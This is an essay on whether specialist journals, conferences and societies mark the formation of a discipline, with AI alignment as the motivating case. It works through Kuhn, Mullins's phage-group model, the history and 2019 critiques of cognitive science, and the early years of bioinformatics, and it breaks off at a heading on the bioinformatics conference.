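# Journals, conferences and societies as signs of a discipline: the case of AI alignment

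## Why journals, conferences and societies are taken as signs of a discipline

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems. Researchers have written thousands of papers and forum posts on alignment, but for most of the field's history they had no journal of their own. The Alignment Journal began inviting submissions only around the end of summer 2026. Before then, much of their work came out at small meetings attached to machine-learning conferences or on the Alignment Forum website. A chemist would find these arrangements unusual, because a science usually has a journal everyone reads, a big annual meeting and a society that runs both.

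Historians and philosophers of science often treat a specialist journal, a regular conference and a learned society as signs that a discipline has formed. A discipline here means a field with its own problems and standards, and the means to train, certify and employ people who work on those problems. A field can contain a lot of clever research without being a discipline.

### The kinds of venue

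A venue is any place where people present or publish research: a journal, a conference, a workshop or a forum. Venues differ partly in what an author may do with the paper afterwards. Archival publication makes a paper the permanent version of record, and its author cannot then publish the same work elsewhere. Journals publish this way, as do many conferences through their main track, whose fully reviewed papers appear in the proceedings (the published collection of accepted papers). A workshop is a smaller meeting, often attached to a conference, with lighter review and usually no archival publication, so an author can present unfinished work there and still send it to a journal. A preprint is a paper that its author posts publicly before peer review, or without it.

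A learned society is a self-governing membership body of researchers that typically runs a journal, meetings and prizes. According to *The Scientific Literature and Elements of Scientometrics*, the first scientific journals began as the official records of societies' meetings. Schaffner (1994), in *The future of scientific journals*, gives more weight to the letters that scientists sent one another, which Henry Oldenburg turned into the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in 1665. In both accounts, early journals served people who were already in touch.

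### Kuhn's claim and its limits

The best-known statement of the link between institutions and disciplines comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In "The Route to Normal Science", the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" to mean a scientific achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

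Kuhn's main example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as fundamental and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others gave attraction and repulsion equal standing, and a third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each group had trouble explaining effects that another group treated as central. The fluid theorists' attempts to bottle the fluid produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for his theory. After that, electricians stopped debating fundamentals and began to build special equipment for narrow questions. Those who held to the older views were left outside the profession. Franklin reported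 that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

Kuhn wrote that in the sciences, the founding of specialist journals and societies and the claim to a place in the curriculum have "usually been associated with a group's first reception of a single paradigm". He states only an association, but his surrounding argument suggests that the paradigm leads to the institutions. Researchers who can take a shared achievement for granted no longer need to rebuild the field from first principles in each major work. They can write for people who already know the background, and such people would understandably want a journal.

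Kuhn hedged the claim in two ways that bear on alignment. He excluded medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside themselves. Alignment is at least partly a field of that kind, since many people work on it to prevent harm and would want results whether or not anyone had agreed on the foundations. He also confined the claim to a period that began early in the nineteenth century, when the institutional pattern of scientific specialisation took shape, and ended shortly before he wrote, when the trappings of specialisation "acquired a prestige of their own". Once a journal brings prestige, a group has a reason to found one even if its members agree on very little. Cognitive science, bioinformatics, machine learning and alignment all built their institutions after Kuhn's cut-off. Read strictly, *The Route to Normal Science* does not justify inferring a paradigm from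 a journal in any of them.

### Finding the community first

Kuhn's definitions are also circular, as he conceded in his 1969 Postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He had defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as people who share a paradigm.

Suppose someone argues that alignment is not a discipline because its researchers share no paradigm, and infers the lack of a paradigm from the lack of a journal. The argument is flawed because it uses no evidence about what the researchers believe or which results they accept. By the same reasoning, founding a journal would immediately make alignment a discipline.

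Kuhn's remedy was to identify the community by other means first, then study its members' behaviour to find out what they share. He thought it was easy to identify large groups such as physicists or chemists, because the subject of a person's highest degree, the professional societies they belong to and the journals they read are ordinarily more than enough. For small specialties of perhaps a hundred people, an observer has to look at who attends special conferences, who receives drafts before publication, who writes to whom and who cites whom. On this approach, a journal is evidence that a group exists and of roughly who is in it, but what the group agrees about has to be studied separately. A group without a journal can still be found, though it takes more work.

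Kuhn also retreats from the earlier chapter in the Postscript, where he says that a field's passage to maturity need not coincide with its first paradigm, because even the competing schools of the early period each share something like a paradigm. With maturity, the field gains a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever person who works at them will succeed. Whether alignment has a paradigm of this kind is a more useful question than whether everyone in the field holds the same theory.

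Thomas Kuhn points out that there was no physics community before the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged to form one, and that heat was a subject of research for a long time without belonging to any single community. Alignment could likewise be a subject that several groups share, so having a name for it does not show that its researchers form one community. Kuhn also describes chemists after Dalton, who shared the ideas of constant proportion, multiple proportion and combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Similarly, alignment researchers who disagree about how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster may or may not share methods and standards of evidence, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

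### How a specialty forms: the phage group

Kuhn's example of a community that would have been hard to spot in advance was the phage group, a loose set of scientists who studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and helped create molecular biology. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins based a general model on this group in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) summarises the model and criticises it at length.

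Mullins followed four kinds of tie between scientists: serious talk about current research, co-authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. As these ties increase, a group passes through four stages. It starts as a "paradigm group", which may be only two established scientists who see a problem in a similar way and may never have met. It then becomes a network, in which pairs and threes keep in regular contact and recruit one another. Most of these people do not yet think of themselves as a group, and the process stops there without some research breakthrough. In the third stage, a cluster, they do see themselves as a group, and outsiders have a name for them. A cluster normally has three or more PhDs and some graduate students, gathered around key figures at one or a few institutions, and it still depends on personal ties. The group becomes a specialty when it has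 a regular process for training people and recruiting them into posts that institutions recognise as belonging to that specialty. By then its students have found jobs elsewhere and the group is no longer close-knit.

The phage group started very small. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, met Salvador Luria at the end of 1940, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Luria later said that they were probably the only people then interested in phage from the standpoint of molecular biology. Delbrück realised that ordinary university conditions would not bring him enough students soon enough to keep up the momentum of their early discoveries, so he started a summer course at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory in New York. (Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, dates the first course to 1945; Harvey dates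 the start of systematic recruitment to 1946.) In 1952 about fifty people met at an abbey near Paris for the first International Phage Symposium, as the biologist Gunther Stent recalled in a passage reproduced by History of Information. More than forty per cent of the group were physicists. Turnover was high throughout, and most of the earliest members did not stay.

In Harvey's account, neither the stages nor the phage story depends on a journal. The course was the institution that mattered, because it trained people to do the work. Mullins's test for a specialty is also about training and posts, so it is closer to the last part of the definition of a discipline given above than to counting journals.

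However, Mullins's model needs to be used carefully. Harvey objects that the phage group got its name and list of members only in retrospect, so Mullins was tracing the growth of something that historians had partly assembled. He also objects that the tidy sequence hides how deliberately the group was formed. Delbrück and other physicists had decided in 1933–34 to move into biology, and Harvey cites a description of the later recruiting as a "plot". Mullins acknowledged that most groups fail and that a group needs an organiser, a training centre and money, but he did not try to explain why some groups get these and others do not. He also extended the model to American sociology, but Harvey found his history of the Chicago sociologists seriously inaccurate. This leaves the model as a description of one well-studied case, with an order of events that one can look for in others.

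### What a venue does

Librarians and publishers have listed the jobs that a journal performs. Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Changes in the value chain*, name four: registration, certification, awareness and archiving. Schaffner adds the distribution of rewards and the building of scientific communities. *Background*, a 2019 essay from Mathematical Sciences Publishers (MSP), discusses similar jobs and sorts them by whether they still require a journal. Together, the lists contain six jobs.

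| Job | What it involves | Does it still need a journal, according to MSP? |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a claim | Recording who found something first | No, other means do it easily |
| Certifying it | Having experts judge whether the result is sound | Yes |
| Spreading it | Getting it to readers, and helping them choose what to read | Distribution no, selection yes |
| Preserving it | Fixing a permanent version of record | No |
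| Giving career credit | Helping employers and funders decide whom to back | Yes |
| Marking who belongs | Outlining a subfield and the community around it | Perhaps not |

MSP publishes journals, so it has an interest in finding them indispensable, but it concedes a lot in the right-hand column. Posting a dated preprint on a stable server establishes priority and distributes and stores the paper at almost no cost.

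Journals may never have been especially good at spreading results. Schaffner reports that a study sponsored by the American Psychological Association in the early 1960s found that the first formal report of a project normally appeared at least eighteen months after the work began. More than half of the reports in the core journals were each likely to be read by less than 1 per cent of a random sample of psychologists, and no report was likely to be read by more than 7 per cent. Psychologists also learned of new work in other ways, including through preprints, which 40 per cent of authors sent out. But those preprints went to about ten people on average, so psychologists who didn't receive them still needed the journals. The internet has since let preprints reach many more people. Much of the informal discussion was also about published papers, so it is hard to see journals and informal communication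 as competing.

Certifying an article involves more than checking that it is correct. Roosendaal and colleagues take up a description of peer review as a negotiation over how large a claim an article may make, in which larger claims bring higher standing and harder bargaining. This negotiation requires author and reviewer to have some shared idea of what would justify the claim. A field without this shared idea can still run a journal, but its reviewers will be negotiating over the standards as well as the paper.

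Journals took on these six functions gradually. Formal peer review began in the middle of the eighteenth century, decades after the first journals, and according to Schaffner took about two hundred years to be fully accepted across the sciences. Some people have proposed separating the functions. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment of 2012, for instance, asks employers and funders to judge research without regard to the journal it appeared in.

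### Symptom, cause or one arrangement among several

All this leaves three ways of reading a new journal or society, and they lead to different expectations.

A journal may be a symptom of intellectual agreement, which is the natural reading of Kuhn's second chapter. If this reading is right, people in the field should widely accept some achievement as a model before the journal appears, and its early issues should show authors working on recognisably similar problems by similar standards. A journal founded before such agreement should struggle, either because its papers have little to do with one another or because good authors keep sending their best work to older fields. On this reading, alignment's thin institutions reflect unsettled foundations, and a new journal would not settle them.

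Alternatively, the institution may cause agreement. Reviewers who hold every author to the same standards, and courses that teach every newcomer the same techniques, could create a new consensus. We would then expect the institution to be founded early, often by a few organisers or an outside funder, and citations, methods and jobs to converge later. The phage course fits this fairly well, although Delbrück and Luria had already made discoveries when they began to recruit. The founding of the journal *Cognitive Science* is an obvious candidate for another example. A warning from MSP counts against this reading: "If you merely build it, often nobody will come." It concerns forum-like review of papers after publication, an attractive idea that has changed little in practice.

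The remaining possibility is that journals and societies are only one of several ways to get the six jobs done. If so, some mature fields should manage without a leading journal or a strong society, and a new journal should make a difference only where a job is not being done. An older study that Schaffner cites links heavy informal communication to a small number of institutions, a single organisation that contains most of the researchers, many ties between teachers and students, and long commitments to the area. This suggests that informal arrangements are most likely to be enough under those conditions. A field that outgrows them should have trouble first with selection and credit, because researchers can no longer rely on knowing one another's work. MSP estimates that the number of citable items across all scholarship grows by about 8 per cent a year, doubling every nine years, and argues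 that this glut makes filtering more necessary.

Founding dates alone are not enough to distinguish these readings, which may all be true of one field at different times. The order of events helps, and so does what happens after a venue opens: who submits to it, whether employers give credit for work published there, and whether people who disagreed before it opened still disagree in the same way ten years later.

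## Cognitive science: a journal, a society and Sloan Foundation money

Cognitive science is the study of the mind by several disciplines, usually listed as psychology, linguistics, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. Its journal began in 1977 and its society in 1979, and the Sloan Foundation paid for some of the early activity. In 2019 six researchers examined whether a coherent field had formed, and other cognitive scientists disputed their answer. The case therefore has a clear order of events and a long record of what followed.

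### The name and the funder

The research was about twenty years older than the institutions. In the first half of the twentieth century, experimental psychology in the United States came to be dominated by behaviourists, who held that psychology could be a science only if it studied behaviour, because nobody can observe a mental event publicly. The psychologist George Miller trained as a behaviourist but gave up the approach in the 1950s. His paper *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003) dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky presented his theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought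 were parts of something larger, though nobody there thought it needed a name.

Harvard then used the name "cognitive studies", Carnegie-Mellon used "information-processing psychology", and La Jolla, home of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), used "cognitive science". Miller dates all three to about 1960, which must be too early for La Jolla, since UCSD's *Department History* dates the campus itself to 1961. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* traces the first printed uses of "cognitive science" to two books of 1975. *Explorations in Cognition*, by a group of UCSD psychologists, ended by suggesting that people from linguistics, AI and psychology might be creating a new field of that name. The computer scientist Daniel Bobrow and the psychologist Allan Collins put the term in the subtitle of the other book.

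According to Miller, the choice of name made little difference until the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation took an interest in 1976. The Foundation had just finished a programme, which Miller considers highly successful, to support the then-new field of neuroscience. Two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They needed a name for this step and chose "cognitive science".

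Miller heard about the plan in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington of the Sloan Foundation. As Miller remembers it, Klivington had spoken to people at MIT, including Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and was thinking of advising the Foundation to fund AI. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then be spent on computers, and that AI was only one part of a much bigger movement. The Foundation was sensitive at the time to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so it was glad to hear the case for a wider group. Miller named six disciplines, with psychology, linguistics and computer science at the centre and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy at the edge. The list began at least partly as an argument about who should get a grant, but critics were still measuring the field against it in 2019.

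### The journal and its first authors

The journal *Cognitive Science* had a narrower base. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, names its founders as Allan Collins, Roger Schank, Donald Norman and Eugene Charniak. Schank and Charniak worked in AI, while Collins and Norman were psychologists who leaned strongly towards it. Some accounts date the journal to 1976, but the first volume is from 1977 and opens with a two-page piece by Collins, "Why Cognitive Science". The Sloan Foundation did not have its report on the state of the field by then, and neither Gentner nor Miller credits the foundation with founding the journal.

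Abrahamsen and Bechtel looked at where contributors to the first volume worked. Eight articles came from computer science, six from psychology and one from both. None came from a department of linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience or anthropology.

Most of these articles were about computational models, so the contributors did share a way of working. They treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules and tried out their ideas by writing programs. Schank's work with the psychologist Robert Abelson is typical. They proposed that people understand everyday events using "scripts", stored outlines of what normally happens. Their restaurant script had roles (a diner, a server), scenes (entering, ordering, eating, leaving) and a usual sequence of actions for each scene. A program with such scripts could read a simple story and answer questions about steps the story had skipped,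 such as whether a man who ordered a meal and paid for it had eaten.

This roughly fits Kuhn's account, which suggests that a journal is a symptom of agreement. People who already shared a method started the journal, and the papers in its first volume resembled one another. But the agreement covered only the border between AI and psychology, not the other four disciplines on Miller's list. In most of those, researchers had their own reasons for keeping their distance. Abrahamsen and Bechtel note that Chomsky, whose early influence was greatest outside linguistics, took very little from the other fields in return. Cognitive scientists followed neuroscience in these years but made no major attempt to connect their work to it.

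### The 1978 report and the grants

The Foundation wanted a report on the state of the field and assembled a committee from the field's disciplines to write it. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Miller recalls that everyone knew their own subject and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, the experts in one discipline were no longer willing to judge another. In the end each of them summarised their own field, and Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker "patched together" the report. A second committee of experts reviewed it and the Foundation accepted it, but nobody published it.

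Despite this, the report gave cognitive science a single purpose. Gentner quotes its claim that "a common research objective" had brought the field into existence, which was to discover what the mind can represent and compute, and how the brain does it. The report's only figure set the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon. A line joined each pair that already shared a well-defined area of research, as psychology and linguistics did in psycholinguistics. The figure had eleven of the fifteen possible lines. By 2003 Miller believed he could fill in all fifteen with respectable research.

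Even a complete hexagon would show only that some people worked across each pair of disciplines. A psycholinguist and someone who studies the evolution of the brain may still have nothing to say to each other. I think the meeting in Kansas City is better evidence of how far the six disciplines had come together, because reviewers for a journal must judge work from outside their own field, and the committee members would not do this.

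The Foundation then made grants to several universities, on condition that they spend the money on communication between disciplines. One grant went to UCSD, and a smaller one went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical College, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. A different journal, Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1979), which publishes open commentary by researchers from many fields, also acknowledged a Sloan grant. The money went towards the editorial costs of starting up and towards computer searches to help choose topics and commentators. The journal's associates, from whom it drew commentators, included Miller, Norman, Schank and Thomas Kuhn.

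Miller writes that interdisciplinary seminars and symposia flourished for several years. The Foundation did not follow up the programme. Some veterans doubt that the programme succeeded, or that there is now anything that can be called cognitive science. Miller prefers the plural, "the cognitive sciences".

### Two meetings in La Jolla

UCSD's grant led to the La Jolla Conference on Cognitive Science in 1979, which the organisers announced as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Collins, Schank and Norman incorporated the Society that year, and it took over the journal in 1980. So the Foundation's money helped the Society more directly than it helped the journal, and both outlasted the programme. Philanthropic money also supports a venue in alignment.

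Formal training came later. In the decade after the conference, UCSD created an interdisciplinary PhD, and in 1986 it decided to set up a department of cognitive science, by its own account the first in the world. The field's journal was already nine years old by then, whereas the phage group had begun with a course.

By that time cognitive scientists no longer all shared the founders' method. In June 1979 UCSD had hosted another, much smaller conference, at which neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and engineers discovered how much their projects on artificial neural networks had in common. Norman, one of the Society's three founders, co-hosted the meeting. Such a network learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, so nobody has to write down rules for it. In 1986 a group that had formed at UCSD published *Parallel Distributed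 Processing*, two volumes on these networks, and defenders of symbols and rules attacked the books at length.

Gentner remembers scathing dismissals on both sides, but the journal published the network researchers and the annual conference gave them a hearing. She regards this openness as essential to the field's success. It also means that a journal is not reliable evidence of a paradigm. *Cognitive Science* began with something close to a shared method, and by 1990 it had continued for several years after its contributors stopped agreeing about that method.

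### The test forty years on

*What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the six disciplines had grown into one science, using two indicators from publications and two from universities. Two critiques, *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) and *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (Schunn, 2019), restate much of the data. The table draws on all three articles.

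| Indicator | What Núñez and colleagues examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Author affiliations | All 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychologists dominate, and anthropologists are almost absent |
| Citation patterns | Citations to and from the journal in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | The journal falls in with psychology journals |
| Doctoral training of faculty | The fields in which members of cognitive science departments took their PhDs | Many trained in psychology and none in anthropology, and the mix differs between departments |
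| Curricula | What cognitive science programmes teach | No consensus, and no compulsory course in anthropology |

Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". Their conclusion depends on a distinction between multidisciplinary work, in which several disciplines cooperate but stay separate, and interdisciplinary work, in which they combine. They accept that cognitive science began as multidisciplinary but argue that it never became interdisciplinary. They also apply a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that people in a research programme share a "hard core" of assumptions and judged a programme by whether it kept making progress.

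*Topics in Cognitive Science*, the Society's second journal, published eleven commentaries on the article. Many of the commentators had a stake in the field's reputation, so their concessions are stronger evidence than their defences.

### Who writes for the journal

The commentators concede most on author affiliations. Schunn sees no point in debating psychology's weight in the field. Some years earlier, Gentner had examined the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* from 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008, and found that psychologists' share of the papers rose from about a quarter to more than half. She predicted that, at that rate, psychologists would write all of the journal's papers by 2038.

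She also reports newer figures from Cooper's *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science* (2019), which tracked the fields that authors listed when submitting papers. Psychology accounted for 78.0 per cent of submissions in 2002–2006 and 70.7 per cent in 2015–2019, so its share may have levelled off. Linguistics rose from 21.3 to 25.2 per cent, though much of the gain was in psycholinguistics, which could equally count as psychology. AI and computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a paper can belong to more than one field.) Schunn writes that cognitive psychology has always been the most prominent field, but computer scientists outnumbered psychologists in the first volume.

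Bender objects that counts like these should be compared with the size of each field. Psychologists' main association in the United States has more than 118,000 members, while the anthropologists' equivalent has about 10,000, few of whom study cognition. Even if members of both groups were equally keen to write for *Cognitive Science*, psychologists would still write far more of the papers. Affiliations can also mislead, because anthropologists who work on cognition often end up in other departments, as Bender did.

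The baseline explains the shortage of anthropologists well, but not the changes over time. Psychologists presumably outnumbered anthropologists in 1978 too, when they wrote only a quarter of the papers. And the share of submissions from AI and computer science more than halved while computer science was growing.

Gentner makes two points that would help to explain this. She suggests that many AI researchers now work in industry, on projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. She also asks reviewers for the journal and the conference to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on human subjects, and to accept a well-designed simulation or an analysis of a body of text instead. She does not count how often reviewers make this demand, so it is hard to know how many papers it has kept out. But if she is right, the journal did help to create a common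 standard, as one would expect if institutions cause agreement. The standard came from psychology, and it made the journal less welcoming to the computer scientists who had helped to found it.

Bender also defends the field by arguing that a single journal cannot represent it. She examined the 495 publications from the first ten years of *Topics in Cognitive Science*, 2009 to 2018. Of these, 442 belonged to 42 themed collections, or "topics", and the rest were prize papers from conferences. She searched the titles and keywords of the 442 for terms related to anthropology, archaeology, culture and indigenous peoples. Thirty-seven dealt explicitly with anthropology, and another 18 dealt with culture or used anthropological methods. Together they made up 12 per cent of the topic contributions, and 13 of the 42 topics had some anthropological content.

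The 12 per cent is less encouraging than it looks. The topic with the most contributions was the role of anthropology in cognitive science, so Bender's count includes researchers discussing whether and how the discipline belongs. The editors of *Topics* also recruit neglected work, whereas the editors of *Cognitive Science*, as Bender points out, can only choose from what authors send them. Her figures show that the Society can publish anthropological work when its editors seek it out. They are weak evidence of whether anthropologists would contribute without that effort, and Bender agrees that her caveats do not substantially change the overall picture.

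The finding on affiliations is therefore still a sound description of who writes for the journal. It is weaker evidence about ideas, because a psychologist can use a concept from anthropology without anyone noticing its origin. Bender's examples include distributed cognition, the view that thinking can be spread across several people and their tools.

### Who cites whom

The citation analysis is the weakest part of the evidence. Núñez and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar journals first, then groups those groups until they form a tree. Each journal sits on only one branch. Schunn points out that a tree therefore cannot show a journal's ties to several branches, which a journal that draws on several disciplines ought to have. Citation-based maps of science usually look like networks with loops, and at least one shows cognitive science as a node connected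 to many other disciplines.

He also argues that the method is likely to put the journal with psychology because so many of its authors are psychologists, who cite the literature they know. If so, the citation result partly repeats the affiliation result and should not count as a second piece of evidence. Schunn also finds a pattern in the clusters that is hard to reconcile with the claim that psychology has absorbed the field. Between 2000 and 2014, *Cognitive Science*, *Cognition* and later *Topics* formed an increasingly tight group and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology.

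Bender also points out that citations between journals miss much anthropological work, because anthropologists prefer to write books and those who study cognition often publish outside anthropology journals. She cites a 2008 article in *Cognitive Science* by Astuti and Harris on how people in rural Madagascar understand death. More than half of its 51 references were to anthropological work, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals. Even if *Cognitive Science* published many more articles like it, an analysis of citations between journals would show little change.

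Schunn wants someone to redo the analysis with a wider range of models. *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields* (2022) applies topic modelling, a way of finding themes in large collections of text, to the field's literature to detect subjects that have newly appeared or died out. This avoids the trouble with affiliations and citations, but it doesn't show whether the field's disciplines are coming closer together, since a field can take up new subjects without that happening.

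### Who trains the next generation

Critics objected much less to the two indicators from universities. Bender admits that these will not please anyone committed to cognitive science. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, reply that the criteria do not reflect the field's true nature, and they believe it is thriving in research and education. It may well be, but the people who run popular programmes can still disagree about what a cognitive scientist needs to know.

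Schunn accepts that departments differ and argues that they should. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute is heavier in psychology, Johns Hopkins in linguistics and Central European University in neuroscience. No department can cover every contributing discipline well, and all of them compete for students and money, so it makes sense for each to specialise. Variety also protects the field, because a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt every department if they all relied on neuroscience. He adds that psychology might fail the same test, because cognitive psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, one of the first topics they studied.

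This is a reasonable explanation of why the programmes differ, but it does not change the finding. If a discipline needs a means of training and certifying people, it matters that a doctorate in cognitive science can mean rather different things at Johns Hopkins and at Rensselaer, and that so many of the people who teach in these departments trained in psychology. Cognitive science has the posts that Mullins expected of a specialty, but people from an older discipline hold many of them. Age explains some of this, since professors who took their doctorates before the late 1980s could hardly have taken them in a cognitive science department. For that reason, the indicator would be worth measuring again in twenty years.

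### Whether integration was the aim

Several commentators think Núñez and colleagues blame the field for failing to reach a goal it never had. Gentner sent their article to Norman and Collins and asked whether the founders had meant cognitive science to have a cohesive subject matter and integrated theories. Norman answered that he "most definitely did NOT" expect cognitive scientists to arrive at one shared view of cognition. Collins said he had not thought about it and doubted that Schank or Norman had. They had wanted a journal about the theoretical interactions between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Cooper agrees that many early researchers never intended to build one coherent field, and he considers Lakatos's standard the wrong one for a whole discipline.

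Norman and Collins were recalling events of forty years earlier, just after receiving an article that called their project a failure, so some defensiveness would be natural. Still, their answers fit the journal's first volume. The hope of unity is easier to find on the funder's side. The Sloan report announced a common objective, and Miller, who helped to edit it, admits that he cannot resist the "original dream of a unified science". *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, another of the commentaries, takes a middle position, arguing that the field has left the path its founders anticipated but is alive and well. This assumes that the founders shared a path, but they do not seem to have agreed on one.

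Gentner also argues that pluralism is good for the field. She compares cognitive scientists to people who have six native languages among them and have met to solve a problem. They are unlikely to develop a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others, and most of the useful conversations will be between two or three of them. If the field had settled on one framework early, she argues, it would have missed neural networks and later ideas about the role of the body in thought. Although she rejects the standard that Núñez and colleagues apply to the data on affiliations, she is more worried than Bender by the number of psychologists, because these conversations need people from more than one discipline.

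In *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* (2020), their reply to the eleven commentaries, Núñez and colleagues maintained their position. They again pointed to the field's lack of a conceptual core, the imbalance between its disciplines and the lack of a coherent curriculum at the institutions that grant degrees in it. Pluralism is a fair answer to the first complaint, since, as Norman says, no discipline has a single coherent view, not even physics. But physics students learn a settled set of foundations, as Schunn observes, and most of the content of introductory physics courses is over a century old. Cognitive science had nothing comparable in 2019, after forty-two years with a journal and forty with a society.

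## Bioinformatics: a conference, a society and a renamed journal

Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data, especially the sequences of genes and proteins. Many practitioners call it computational biology. Like cognitive science, it draws on several older disciplines, but its researchers already shared databases and programs when they founded their conference and society. The journal *Computer Applications in the Biosciences* (CABIOS) began in 1985, the conference Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology (ISMB) in 1993 and the International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) in 1997. CABIOS became *Bioinformatics* in 1998.

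### Why biologists needed shared data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines what the protein does. In the 1950s chemists began to read this order with the Edman method, which removes amino acids one at a time from one end of the chain. The reaction never works completely, so according to *A brief history of Bioinformatics* a single run could cover at most 50 or 60 amino acids, while large proteins have several hundred. Chemists therefore cut large proteins into fragments and read each one, then had to work out how the fragments fitted together.

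Margaret Dayhoff, an American physical chemist, and Robert Ledley wrote a program called Comprotein for an IBM mainframe. In 1965 Dayhoff and her colleagues also compiled the first database of biological sequences, a 95-page printed book covering 65 proteins, according to *Application of artificial intelligence in life science*. Hagen's *The origins of bioinformatics* (2000) notes that computers were already important in molecular biology by then, a decade before anyone could sequence DNA.

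Such a collection is useful because related proteins have similar sequences. If a new protein closely resembles one that biologists already understand, the two probably have a common ancestor and may have similar functions. To measure the resemblance, a program must line up the sequences and allow for letters that evolution has added or removed. For example, GATTACA and GATACA match at six positions if the program leaves a gap opposite one of the Ts. There are far too many ways of lining up two long sequences for a computer to try them all.

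In 1970 Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a way round this. In the form that textbooks now usually give, the program fills in a grid. The cell F(i, j) holds the best score for lining up the first i letters of sequence a with the first j letters of sequence b. The last column of any alignment either pairs two letters or sets a letter from one of the sequences against a gap, so the program needs only three earlier cells to fill in the next one:

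F(i, j) = max { F(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), F(i−1, j) − d, F(i, j−1) − d }

Here s is the score for pairing two letters, which is high if they match, and d is the penalty for a gap. Comparing two proteins of 300 amino acids each takes a grid of about 90,000 cells, which is manageable.

Ouzounis and Valencia (2003) write in *Early bioinformatics*, which they describe as a personal view, that researchers had defined many of the field's later problems by the mid-1970s. Researchers lacked a central store of data and software, and a way to reach it. This was a serious gap, because a biologist who wants to compare a new sequence with all known sequences needs them in one place and in one format.

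In the 1980s, GenBank in the United States and the data library of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) collected DNA sequences from laboratories, and new computer networks distributed them. Each laboratory that deposited a sequence made the collection more useful to the others. *The Keynote*, an article from the European computing consortium ERCIM, reports that the first release of the EMBL library contained 585,433 bases, the letters of DNA. When the article was written, the library had more than 9.6 billion bases and was doubling about every ten months.

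The biochemist Russell Doolittle worked on protein sequences before the number of known sequences began to grow exponentially. Doolittle (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics in Protein Evolution*, recalls that the computer became necessary only with that growth. He thinks bioinformatics matured into a formal discipline in the late 1980s, with a strong push from the plan to sequence the human genome. Ouzounis and Valencia also place its emergence in the 1980s, but give more weight to the algorithms and databases that researchers had built by then.

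### A journal for biologists with small computers

CABIOS shows how practical the early work was. *Computer Applications in the Biosciences, Volume 1*, a page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists 32 pieces for 1985. Judging by their titles, about half dealt with DNA, RNA or protein sequences. These included two programs for the Apple II and a description of GenBank. The others had little in common beyond their use of computers. One explained how to identify species of bacteria with a microcomputer, another recommended the spreadsheet as a general programming tool, and a third described how to transfer data from a radiation counter to an IBM personal computer. Robert Beynon, who wrote the opening pieces of the first two issues, also contributed a curve-fitting program for the BBC Microcomputer.

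These authors presumably wanted to save one another from writing the same programs. They do not seem to have shared a theory, or even a subject. *Bioinformatics Education* notes that many biologists found the databases and tools of the period daunting because the software was hard to use, so a journal of this kind had an obvious readership. It was not yet the journal of a field called bioinformatics, and the founders of the field's main conference came from AI, not from the journal's editorial office.

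### The conference

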